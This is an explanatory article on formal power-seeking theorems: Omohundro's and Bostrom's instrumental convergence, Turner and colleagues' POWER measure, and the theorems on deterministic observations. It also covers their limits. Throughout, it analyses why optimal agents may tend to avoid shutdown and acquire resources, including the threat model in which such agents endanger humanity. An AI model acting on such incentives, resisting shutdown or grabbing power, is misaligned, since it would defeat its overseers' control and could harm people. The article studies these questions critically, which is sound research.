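# What power-seeking theorems cover: deterministic observations, finite sets, and whether resource acquisition follows from formal power

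## What does a power-seeking theorem say?

A power-seeking theorem is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, most of the goals an agent might have favour actions that keep more outcomes available to it. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. The theorems grew out of a worry that staying in operation and gathering resources would be useful to a capable AI system with almost any goal, and that the system might do both in ways that harm people. Philosophers and computer scientists argued for this in prose before anyone tried to prove it.

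### The informal claim

Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early version. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show a number of "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that allows the switch-off scores very poorly by the robot's own measure. A robot that plans ahead will therefore act to prevent it, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. He made the same argument for acquiring space, time, free energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that agents will seek resources because most goals need physical and computational resources, and having more of them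 usually allows better outcomes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal as a means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that certain means raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and few people feel an urge to file a tax return even though doing so serves nearly everybody's ends.

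Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can give an agent large instrumental goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as no other action has higher expected value. But he adds that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or for one that faces rivals of similar strength.

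The thesis matters to arguments about catastrophic risk because it means they don't have to assume that an AI has a malicious goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats, and humans are potential threats as well as physical matter. Alex Turner, who proved several of the theorems, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that power-seeking helps explain something Goodhart's law does not. Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising hard for a proxy tends to produce results that diverge from what the proxy stood for. It explains why an AI system with a slightly wrong goal would do somewhat badly by human standards, but Turner did not think it explained why the result should be so bad that everyone dies.

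In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) identifies two premises that the argument needs besides the thesis. One is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before deploying an agent, that training has removed its default tendency to pursue power. The other is that a superhumanly capable agent that values power instrumentally would endanger humanity. Someone could accept every theorem and still reject the conclusion by denying either premise. Tarsney himself is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

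Other researchers reject the starting point and see the worry as anthropomorphism, a projection of human ambition onto machines. A proof might settle whether most goals favour survival and resources even without any human-like urge.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

The proofs use a few terms from decision theory. An outcome is whatever the agent's goal assigns a value to, such as the final state of the world or the whole history of what the agent observes. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 60% chance of one and a 40% chance of another. A certain outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1.

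A utility function represents the goal. It assigns each outcome a number, higher for better. To find the expected utility of a lottery, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

$$\text{expected utility} = p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + \dots + p_n u_n$$

An expected-utility maximiser always chooses an available lottery with the highest expected utility. For example, if three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, it prefers a lottery with a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the third, which has expected utility 6, to getting the second for certain. As Tarsney points out, expected-utility maximisation is a substantive assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, but it allows any goal, such as calculating pi or curing cancer.

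A maximiser with further choices to make values its position at the expected utility of the best lottery it can still reach. Adding a lottery to the reachable set cannot lower that value, so a position that offers everything another position offers, plus something extra, is never worse. This explains part of the appeal of keeping options open.

That observation applies to few real choices, though, because one set of options rarely contains the other. An agent that stays switched on gives up the outcome in which it shuts down now, and one that shuts down gives up all the others, so neither set contains the other. The theorems compare such sets by swapping the values that a goal assigns to different outcomes and counting how many of the resulting goals favor each set.

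### Six versions of one goal

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to outcome 1, or stay on, which lets it choose between outcome 2 and outcome 3. Its utility function gives one outcome the value 10, one the value 5 and one the value 0. There are six ways to hand out these three values:

| Outcome 1 (shut down) | Outcome 2 (stay on) | Outcome 3 (stay on) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
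| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Four of the six favour staying on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this count with the video game Pac-Man, with a ghost on the left and the way to a cherry or an apple on the right.

Each row is a permuted variant of every other row, with the same three values assigned to different outcomes. Swapping values shows why staying on is best in four rows and shutting down in only two. If shutting down is best in a row, exchanging the value of outcome 1 with that of either outcome 2 or outcome 3 makes staying on best. Each of the two shutdown rows therefore yields two stay-on rows, and all four are different. Staying on is best more often, even without a survival instinct, because it leads to two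 of the three outcomes that could have the highest value.

Any three different values give the same four-to-two split. The split can differ when values tie. With the values 10, 10 and 0, there are only three distinct variants. Staying on does better than shutting down in one of them and equally well in the other two.

The formal definition of "most" allows for such cases by comparing only strict wins. Write A for the outcomes that one action makes available and B for those that the other does. Most goals favour B over A, by a factor of n, when every utility function $u$ satisfies

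$$\#\{\text{variants of } u \text{ for which B is better}\} \;\geq\; n \times \#\{\text{variants of } u \text{ for which A is better}\}$$

In the example n is 2. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the earlier and weaker form of the definition, in which n is 1, so B does at least as well as A in at least half of the variants. The theorems are general because the inequality has to hold for every utility function one might start from, each compared only with its own reshuffled versions. A sceptic therefore cannot avoid the result by proposing an unusual set of values.

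### What "most" leaves open

In these theorems, "most" means most relabellings of a utility function, with each relabelling counted once. It is not a forecast of the goals that real systems will have.

Suppose engineers build machines to perform one task and then shut down, and they succeed in giving nine in ten of them a utility function that ranks outcome 1 highest. Those nine will shut down, but the theorem remains true because four of the six variants still favour staying on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their definition that people may be likelier to specify some variants than others. They note that AI designers usually try to specify a good objective, and add that it may be hard to find variants without bad incentives to seek power. That is a plausible worry about engineering, but they don't prove it.

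Turning the count into a probability requires a further assumption. Tarsney explicitly assumes that, for an agent with a "randomly generated" utility function, any assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as each of its permutations. With three distinct values, four variants in six then becomes a two-in-three chance of staying on. He justifies the assumption on the grounds that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to favour one outcome over another. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly considers a superintelligent agent, called Sia, whose intrinsic desires are wholly unknown. Such ignorance is a fair starting point for a question about goals in general, but it fits less well once somebody has chosen the training data, tested the system and rejected the versions that misbehaved.

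The count also depends on what the modeller treats as a separate outcome. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan raised the case of a Pac-Man game that ends on the same "game over" screen however well the player has done. Turner agreed that agents that care only about where they end up, averaged over the long run, would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. If the final screen also displays the board, there are many possible endings, and most variants favour survival. Merging outcomes 2 and 3 in the table into a single outcome, "still running", likewise removes the majority for staying on.

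Turner did not think that the 2019 paper by itself should be "a significant update for real world AI risk".

### The theorems and what they assume

The core literature consists of six results. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent that allocates resources across regions of a universe, and show that it will take resources it can get without lasting loss unless its utility function gives it a reason not to. Turner and colleagues (2019, with a conference version in 2021) prove that in many Markov decision processes (models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects rewards) most reward functions favour keeping options open, which tends to raise a measure they call POWER. In a 2021 post, Turner extends the argument to finite sets of lotteries in general. Turner and Tadepalli require only that changes to the agent's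 settings can redirect its choices, not that it choose optimally. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, and find that under simplifying assumptions most of them still lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Tarsney shows that, in decision trees, a random agent is at least as likely to choose a position with a wider range of lotteries as one with a narrower range, but that many positions cannot be ranked this way.

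Philosophers have begun to question these results. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but doubts that power-seeking is one of them, and that David Thorstad thinks the formal results don't show what they are supposed to show. Tarsney's own objection is that the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and environment. Turner's extension had already answered part of this objection, since it doesn't require a goal to be a sum of rewards collected over time.

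The scope of the results depends on four assumptions, all present in the six-row table. First, each action leads to its outcome with certainty. For an agent that acts over many steps, the matching condition is deterministic observations, which means that the agent's actions entirely determine what it observes, so each plan leads to exactly one observation history. Second, the theorems work with finite sets, like the table's three outcomes. Third, values attach only to outcomes, not to the actions taken along the way, and every reshuffling of those values counts as a possible goal. Fourth, the agent always takes the best available option, an idealisation that trained AI systems may not fit.

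Benson-Tilsen and Soares include resources in their model, but the counting theorems contain only outcomes and the options that lead to them. Money, energy and social influence are not in the table. To conclude from the counting theorems that most goals favour acquiring resources, one needs a further premise about how having more resources changes the set of outcomes an agent can reach.

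## What is formal power, and do most goals lead to more of it?

Philosophers disagree about what power is. Turner and colleagues adopted the view that it is the ability to achieve goals in general, because they could turn that into a calculation. Their measure, POWER, is how well an agent can do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. The published theorems show that in certain environments, an action that is better for most goals leads to more POWER, and the converse also holds. In other environments, some of them very simple, the action that leads to more POWER is worse for most goals.

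### States, rewards and visits

The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. At each step, the agent is in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions. The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, so transitions may be stochastic. For example, stepping onto a frozen river might take the agent to the far bank with probability 0.9 and into the water with probability 0.1.

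A reward function represents the goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A goal that depends on the order of events therefore fits the model only if the states record that order. Turner's later extension instead assigns values to whole observation histories.

The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. An agent that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on gets a total of

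$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value when γ is 0.9, but only about 0.1% when γ is 0.5. An agent with γ close to 1 is therefore farsighted.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, Turner and colleagues use visit distributions, which list how much time a policy leads the agent to spend in each state, with later visits discounted:

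$$\text{visits to } s' = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \times \text{probability of being in } s' \text{ after } t \text{ steps}$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy takes the agent from state 1 to state 2, where it stays forever. State 1 gets a visit count of 1, and state 2 gets 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. The counts always sum to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here.

The policy's value under a reward function is the sum, over all states, of each state's visit count times its reward. Dividing the counts by 10 would turn them into probabilities, so this is an expected-utility calculation up to a scale factor. The visit distributions available from a state are the agent's options, and the reward function determines their ranking. A stochastic transition spreads the visits over more states but doesn't otherwise change the calculation.

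### How to calculate POWER

For a state s, the definition is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Big(\text{average of } V^*_R(s,\gamma) \;-\; \text{average of } R(s)\Big)$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value, the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from s under the reward function R. Both averages are over a probability distribution of reward functions, which the modeller has to choose. The formula subtracts the present state's reward because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step. Otherwise the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

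Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure by drawing each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. Their example compares three kinds of state. In a terminal state, the agent can only stay put. In a state with a brief excursion, it can stay or step to a neighbouring state, but it must return on the next step. In a state with two lasting options, it can also stay at the neighbour indefinitely.

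| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | POWER | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 5.00 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Brief excursion | 5.79 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0.588 |
| Two lasting options | 6.50 | 2/3 | 0.667 |

The average of one draw is 1/2, and the average of the better of two is 2/3. The middle formula combines these values. On odd-numbered steps, the agent can be in whichever of the two states is better, which is worth 2/3 on average. On even-numbered steps, it is back where it started, or never left, which is worth 1/2 on average. Each even step counts γ times as much as the odd step before it, so the weighted average is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ). An agent that cares about little beyond the next step gets nearly the 2/3 it would get with two lasting options. For a very farsighted agent, the average falls towards 7/12 because the agent cannot stay in the neighbouring state, even if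 that state is better.

Counting reachable states would miss this difference. The agent can reach two states from each non-terminal state, but only one of those starting points lets it stay in either. Turner and colleagues make a related criticism of empowerment, an older measure of how much information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe a set number of steps later. In a deterministic world, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of observations the agent could bring about. Whoever uses the measure must choose the number of steps, and in one of the paper's small examples the result keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even.

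Delay before a choice also lowers POWER. With uniform rewards, if an agent must take ℓ steps with no choices before reaching a state, its POWER at the start is a weighted average of 1/2 and the POWER of that state, with weights 1−γ^ℓ and γ^ℓ. When γ is 0.9, five forced steps before the state with two lasting options lower POWER from 0.667 to about 0.598. Steps that the agent can undo matter less. If it can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by less than (1−γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

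The definition assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function, which can give odd results. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. An appendix by Turner and colleagues gives the example of an agent with an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to one ending, another action leads to a different one, and all the others lead to a third. For a perfect, farsighted planner with uniform rewards, the second state has POWER 3/4 and the first has 2/3. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare endings, so in practice it can reach one ending from the second state and two from the first. The appendix therefore defines a variant of POWER that uses the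 best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible policy.

### When most goals favour the larger set of options

The main theorems compare two actions without calculating optimal policies. They depend on whether the visit distributions available after one action contain a copy of those available after the other. They do if swapping the names of some states turns every distribution available after the second action into one available after the first. Turner and colleagues call such swaps symmetries of the environment.

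The three states in the table show how this works. From the state with two lasting options, the agent can do everything it can do from the state with a brief excursion, with the names changed, because it can choose to return from the neighbour. So that state's set of options contains a copy of the other state's set, plus the option of staying at the neighbour.

Suppose, then, that the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action b. Turner and colleagues prove two things about such a choice, for every discount rate:

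- Action a tends to lead to at least as much POWER as b. This requires that the agent cannot get back to the present state after taking b.
- Action a tends to be optimal at least as often as b. This requires that the agent can reach the states lying beyond a and b only by taking one of those two actions at the fork, or an action with identical effects.

The condition on the optimality result rules out a third action that leads to the same places more quickly. If there were one, *a* could contain many options and still be a poor way of getting to them. The theorem also has a strict form. If *a* offers an extra option that is best for at least one reward function, the tendency is towards *a* and not *b*.

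"Tends to" has the meaning of "most" given earlier, except that the theorems permute distributions over reward functions as well as single reward functions. For every distribution, at least as many of its permuted variants favour a as favour b. If the distribution draws each state's reward independently from the same source, relabelling the states leaves it unchanged, so it has only one variant and the inequality holds for the distribution itself.

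Exact copies are rare because the routes must match in timing as well as in number. The other main theorem avoids this difficulty by considering an agent that maximizes only its average reward over the long run. The states it passes through before settling don't affect that average. It might settle in a terminal state or in a cycle of several states, or, if transitions are stochastic, it might keep moving among states and spend a fixed proportion of its time in each. Each of these long-run patterns counts as one option.

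If a larger set of such patterns contains a copy of a smaller set, and the states in these two sets appear in no other long-run pattern that could be optimal, then most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller one. In the simplest case, the larger set has two endings and the smaller has one, which gives the four-to-two count in the six-row table.

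Most reward functions do not make it optimal to settle permanently in any one particular state, provided that the agent could settle in some other single state instead. The agent might still pass through that state on the way to another, but it cannot do so if the state is terminal, because a terminal state has no exit. If the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether. An early draft by Turner and colleagues quantifies this for the simplest environments, in which every worthwhile course of action ends in a single state and rewards are independent and identically distributed. With 100 possible endings, any particular one is best for 1% of goals.

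### More POWER does not mean that more goals choose it

Formally, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to higher expected POWER in the next state. The definition concerns where the action leads, so it implies nothing about the agent's motives. It also doesn't imply that most goals favour the action.

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2019) gives a counterexample, suggested by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, to the claim that most goals lead to more formal power. In the example, you can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. After trade school you can still go to college. If only the careers carry reward, and every way of rewarding them is equally likely, each career is best for a third of goals, so going straight to college is best for two thirds. Yet trade school has more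 POWER, because all three careers are open from there and only two from college. With uniformly distributed rewards and a very farsighted agent, POWER is 3/4 at trade school and 2/3 at college.

POWER at trade school measures how well you could do from there, averaged across all goals. But you start outside both schools with one particular goal. If your best career needs a college education, going to trade school first would only delay it. The extra career raises the average across all goals, even though it doesn't help with two thirds of them.

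The theorem on copies doesn't apply here, although trade school seems to offer everything college does and more. College leads straight to two careers. Trade school leads straight to a third, but it leads to the two college careers only after a further stage, which no relabelling can remove. The theorem on long-run averages does apply. It correctly implies that more goals end in one of the two college careers than in the third, but not that people take the route through the school with more POWER.

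In an appendix to the published paper, Turner and colleagues describe an abstract environment with the same pattern. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. They call seeking POWER a "detour" in cases like this.

An earlier draft of the paper suggests that a better measure of power couldn't remove the mismatch. In its example, one action leads to a state with no further choices and the other leads to a state with one choice still to come. For one skewed distribution of rewards and an agent that cares little about the future, the action that removes all choice is more likely to be optimal. Any sensible measure would rank having one choice above having none, so the mismatch doesn't come from how Turner and colleagues defined POWER.

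An agent that doesn't yet know its goal would be right to seek POWER. In one early draft, Turner and colleagues imagine placing an agent in an environment before giving it a random reward function. If the agent could choose its starting state, it should pick the one with the most POWER. In another draft, an agent receives tasks at intervals, with enough time between them to reach any state. It should use that time to move to the state with the highest average optimal value. A person who doesn't know which career will suit them has a similar reason to prefer trade school. But in the theorems about what most goals favour, each agent knows its own goal, and only the observer trying to predict its behaviour is uncertain about it.

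Uncertainty about the environment might also make high-POWER positions more attractive. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that a position with paths to most other positions will usually keep them even if a few connections break. Gaining power would then be more robust to errors in the agent's map than heading straight for an objective. She offered this as a conjecture about random graphs, but the published theorems assume that the agent optimises for the true environment.

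For an ordinary maximiser with a known goal, evidence that money or computing power raises POWER would not by itself show that most goals favour getting it. One must also show that the detour is short enough, or that the options on the two sides of the fork match in the way the theorems require. TurnTrout admitted that the college example "kills any hope" of a theorem on which agents simply seek the future states with the most power or resources. He still thought agents usually do this, but could no longer say he had proved it.

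### From the 2019 draft to the published theorems

The first version covered only deterministic environments, and its main results assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. It still concluded that optimal, farsighted agents will usually acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Turner and colleagues based this on a theorem linking a set of options' contribution to POWER with the probability that one of those options is optimal. When rewards are uniformly distributed, a set that contributes 100 times as much POWER as another is at least 50 times as likely to contain the best option.

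Shah and Kosoy noticed a problem with the interpretation. Shah explained that each option's contribution to POWER is already weighted by the probability that the option is optimal, so nobody could calculate the contribution without first knowing the probability it was supposed to predict. In December 2019, TurnTrout conceded that the relationship was "a bit tautological". He knew of no error in the proofs, but said he would soften the claims and look for a better theorem.

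A later draft allowed stochastic transitions but kept the independent rewards. It also showed that the layout of an environment doesn't always determine which action is more likely to be optimal. In one small example, two courses of action are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are uniformly distributed. Under a particular distribution that makes high rewards more common than low ones, one of them becomes slightly more likely to be optimal, with a probability of about 51% at γ = 0.9. No rule based only on the map of states can predict both results, so the draft concentrated on conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for a tendency.

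The independence assumption was harder to drop. According to the 2019 draft, very little would be provable without some such assumption, because a distribution can be tailored to make any part of an environment attractive. For example, a distribution that puts all the reward on the shutdown state makes every optimal agent shut down. The published version handles such distributions by comparing each one with its relabelled variants. Relabelling the shutdown distribution produces others that each reward only some other state, and most of those favour staying on. The published result therefore covers every distribution, but it is weaker because it holds only for most variants of each.

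The theorems still assume that the agent behaves optimally and sees the full state it is in. They also assume a finite number of states and actions, because finiteness guarantees that some policy attains the best value. In the published conclusion, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Their remark that seeking control may involve monopolising resources is also a conjecture, because the formal model contains no other agents to take resources from.

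In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) described the theorems as giving "reasonably broad conditions" for instrumental convergence. He also predicted, separately from the proofs, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

Turner dropped the requirement of full observability before the thesis, in his post *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*. He wrote there that the theorems "were never about MDPs [Markov decision processes] anyways". The argument from copies requires finite sets of lotteries, and visit distributions are just one way to supply them.

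## Why do deterministic observations make the theorems easy to apply?

In Markov decision processes, differences in timing often prevent one set of options from containing a copy of another. Turner's 2021 post avoids this problem by letting a goal assign a value to a whole observation history. With deterministic observations, every plan leads to exactly one history. You can swap any of these histories for any other, so you can compare two actions just by counting the histories each makes available.

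### Goals about whole histories

At each step in Turner's model, the agent picks one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many observations. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, T, and the utility function assigns a number to the complete sequence of observations.

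A goal in this model could be to see a red light exactly once, or to see red before green. The model has no states that the agent would need to see in full, so its observations can come from a webcam that shows only one corner of a room.

But determinism limits which facts can be hidden from the agent. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a door is locked, and can only find out by trying the handle. It can't predict what it will observe, so trying the handle leads to a lottery. Observations are deterministic only if hidden facts either don't affect what the agent observes or affect it in ways the agent can already predict. The agent then never needs to see an observation before choosing its next action, so its plan is just a list of actions.

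### Why a certain outcome always has a match

We can write each option as a list of probabilities, one for each possible history. When observations are deterministic, each option leads to one history, so its list is a unit vector, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. If there are three possible histories, an option that leads to the first is (1, 0, 0) and an option that leads to the second is (0, 1, 0).

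Relabelling the histories moves these numbers between slots. Exchanging the first two slots turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), so a single swap can turn any certain outcome into any other. Noisy observations produce lists such as (0.6, 0, 0.4), which you can rearrange into (0, 0.4, 0.6) but not into (0.5, 0.5, 0).

The same reasoning applies to sets of options. If one action leads to two histories and another leads to five different ones, we can pair each of the two with a different one of the five and swap the histories in each pair. The larger set therefore always contains a copy of the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli also require each swap to leave the full set of available options unchanged, which is always true when both histories are available.

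Determinism wouldn't be enough if goals were still about states. In a deterministic Markov decision process, a policy might have a visit count of 1 for one state and 9 for another, and relabelling the states can't turn those into counts of 1, 0.9 and 8.1 for three states. These differences in timing don't matter when the whole history is a single outcome.

The change can also reverse which option most goals favour. In the college example, two thirds of goals favoured going straight to college when only the careers carried value. If goals assign values to whole histories, college offers two histories and trade school offers three, so three fifths of the variants of a goal with no ties favour trade school. A goal can now rank the same career highest when it is reached straight from college and lowest when it is reached through trade school.

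### From swaps to a fraction

Suppose one action makes the set of histories A available, another makes the set B available, and B contains n separate copies of A. If a utility function rates the best history in A above everything in B, swapping the values of A with those of one copy moves the best value into that copy, so the new variant favours B.

Each of the n copies gives one such variant. No two of these are the same, because the location of the best value tells you which copy was involved. Repeating the swap also recovers the original function, so different starting functions give different results. If *a* variants strictly favour A, at least *na* variants must therefore strictly favour B. With N variants in total,

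$$a + na \leq N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \leq \frac{N}{n+1}$$

At most 1 in n + 1 variants strictly favour A. The rest favour B or rank the two actions equally.

Turner stated this rule informally in his previous post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, and Turner and Tadepalli later published a full proof. Only complete copies count. If A has 2 members and B has 51, B contains 25 separate copies of A with one history left over, so the guaranteed share is 25/26, or about 96.15%.

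The earlier post conjectured that the leftover option should count too, which would raise the share to 51/53, or about 96.23%. This is easy to show when outcomes are deterministic. If all the values are different, each of the 53 histories is best in an equal share of the variants, and 51 of those histories are in B. Ties can only increase the share of variants that weakly prefer B.

### Sixteen histories against one

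Turner's main example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image through a webcam. Each action flips one pixel. If the agent flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", meaning that nothing it does afterwards changes what it observes.

In an example with a four-pixel image and a three-step episode, flipping pixel 1 first freezes the picture, so only one history is possible. If the agent flips pixel 2 first, it has two free steps with four choices each, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 histories. These all differ because each new picture shows which pixel has just changed. Flipping pixel 3 and then pixel 4 gives the same final picture as flipping them in the opposite order, but the picture in between is different.

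The set of 16 contains 16 copies of the set of one, so for every utility function, at least 16/17 of its variants (about 94%) rank flipping pixel 2 at least as high as flipping pixel 1.

This fraction compares only two actions, so it doesn't measure how often the agent will choose pixel 2. Flipping pixel 3 first and flipping pixel 4 first also lead to 16 histories each, so there are 49 in total. When no two histories have the same value, pixels 2, 3 and 4 are each the best first move in 16/49 of variants, and pixel 1 is best in 1/49.

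The theorem also covers an action that restricts the agent without killing it. Suppose flipping pixel 1 first limits the agent to flipping pixels 1 and 2 from then on. With two free steps, it can still produce 2 × 2 = 4 histories. The 16 histories available after flipping pixel 2 contain four copies of that set, so the guaranteed share is 4/5.

Both bounds grow with the horizon:

| Free steps | Histories with full control | Histories with two usable pixels | Share preferring full control to death | Share preferring full control to restriction |
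|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 16/17 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,024/1,025 | 32/33 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,048,576/1,048,577 | 1,024/1,025 |

The shares are lower bounds and count indifference as well as strict preference. Turner's version has 100 × 100 pixels and 50 steps, which gives 10¹⁹⁶ histories after survival and one after death. When he restricts the agent to two pixels, 2⁴⁹ histories remain, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. He writes that the larger set contains at least 10¹⁸² copies of the smaller one, but he gets this figure by rounding 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴. The correct figure is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹, which still puts the share extremely close to 1.

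You can often tell which set is larger without knowing their exact sizes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. Suppose the player cares only about what is on the screen at step 1,000. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, because leaving gives access to more rooms, items and scores. Most such goals therefore favour leaving.

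Where the available moves lead matters more than how many there are. If the player will die unless its first move is down the ladder, most goals about later screens favour that move, even though there are four alternatives.

A reader of Turner's post pointed out a similar pattern in computer chess, known as the Beal effect. Among chess programs that score positions at random, those that look further ahead consistently beat those that don't. The programs that look further ahead tend to choose moves that give their own pieces more legal moves later, because a branch with more endings is more likely to contain an extreme score. This is good evidence that counting alone can produce a preference for keeping options open, although Turner's model has no opponent. Counting doesn't explain why mobility also helps to win games, which depends on how chess works.

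### What "always apply" covers

Turner had listed a lack of suitable symmetries among the limits of his earlier theorems. In the 2021 post, he wrote that when observations are deterministic, the theorems "will always apply". This is correct for any two actions in his finite model. Histories available after both actions cancel out, so the comparison depends on the histories available after only one of them.

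But the theorem favours whichever action leads to more distinct histories, which may have nothing to do with survival or wealth. Suppose one action gives the agent a million dollars but locks it in a room where nothing it does changes what it sees. Another leaves it with no money but lets it flip any of four light switches, then flip any of them again. There are 16 histories with the switches and one with the money, so at least 16/17 of the variants of any goal weakly prefer the switches. Similarly, an agent that can choose one of a hundred farewell messages before shutting down has more histories than one that stays on in the locked room. Turner noted that the theorems don't directly show that most goals favour gaining money or social influence.

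Suppose the webcam in the pixel example also showed which button the agent had just pressed, even after death. A dead agent could then produce 16 histories by pressing buttons that do nothing else, as many as a surviving agent could. Each set of histories would contain a copy of the other, so exactly as many variants would favour dying as surviving. Goals that assign values to the agent's actions also produce this tie.

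Turner's post also describes a less artificial way for this to happen. If the world never loses information about its past and the agent sees its full state, each sequence of actions leads to a different state and so to a different history. Two first moves followed by equally many possible sequences will then tie, so a tendency to favor one of them can disappear when the agent sees more of the world.

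Which action leads to more histories can also depend on the horizon. Suppose one action gives the agent ten choices on the next step and none after that, while another gives it two choices on every step. With up to three steps remaining, the first action leads to more histories, because 10 is more than 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With four, the second leads to more, because it gives 16. This isn't a problem for a game with a fixed length. But if an agent has no natural stopping date, somebody has to choose one, which is the same kind of arbitrary choice that Turner and colleagues criticised in empowerment.

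The share of goals that favour survival can be smaller over a whole episode than at a single step. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 shuts the agent down at any step, not only the first. With four pixels and three steps, flipping pixel 2 first leads to 13 histories and flipping pixel 1 first leads to one, so at least 13/14 of variants weakly prefer survival on the first move. But four of the 40 possible histories involve a shutdown before the final step, so if no two histories have the same value, 10% of variants favour shutting down early. As the horizon grows, the share that favours shutdown on the first move falls towards zero, but the share that favours shutdown at some point before the last step approaches 1/9.

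In the earlier post, Turner argued that a result about one situation could carry over to others, because an agent whose goal makes every death state worse than the best alternative will try to avoid death in any situation. His argument was about agents that maximise long-run average reward, for which a death state is worth the same whenever they enter it. But when goals assign values to histories, being shut down on step 10 is a different outcome from being shut down on step 40, and a goal can rank one of them highest.

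A reader of the earlier post also pointed out that describing one branch in more detail than the other gives it more outcomes and so makes it seem more attractive. Doubling the number of outcomes on both sides would leave the ratio unchanged. Turner agreed. In the deterministic model, extra detail adds histories only if the agent's choices affect it, but a modeller still has to decide which details to record. Someone who knows far more about what a working machine can do than about what happens after shutdown may create the majority for survival just by describing survival in more detail.

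In the most serious objection in the comments on the 2021 extension, a reader asked whether the results would still hold if simpler utility functions were more likely than complicated ones. Rohin Shah first replied that they probably would, because you can turn a goal that avoids power into many that seek it by adding a short instruction to swap some values. Another commenter objected that the instruction would also have to specify which swap to make.

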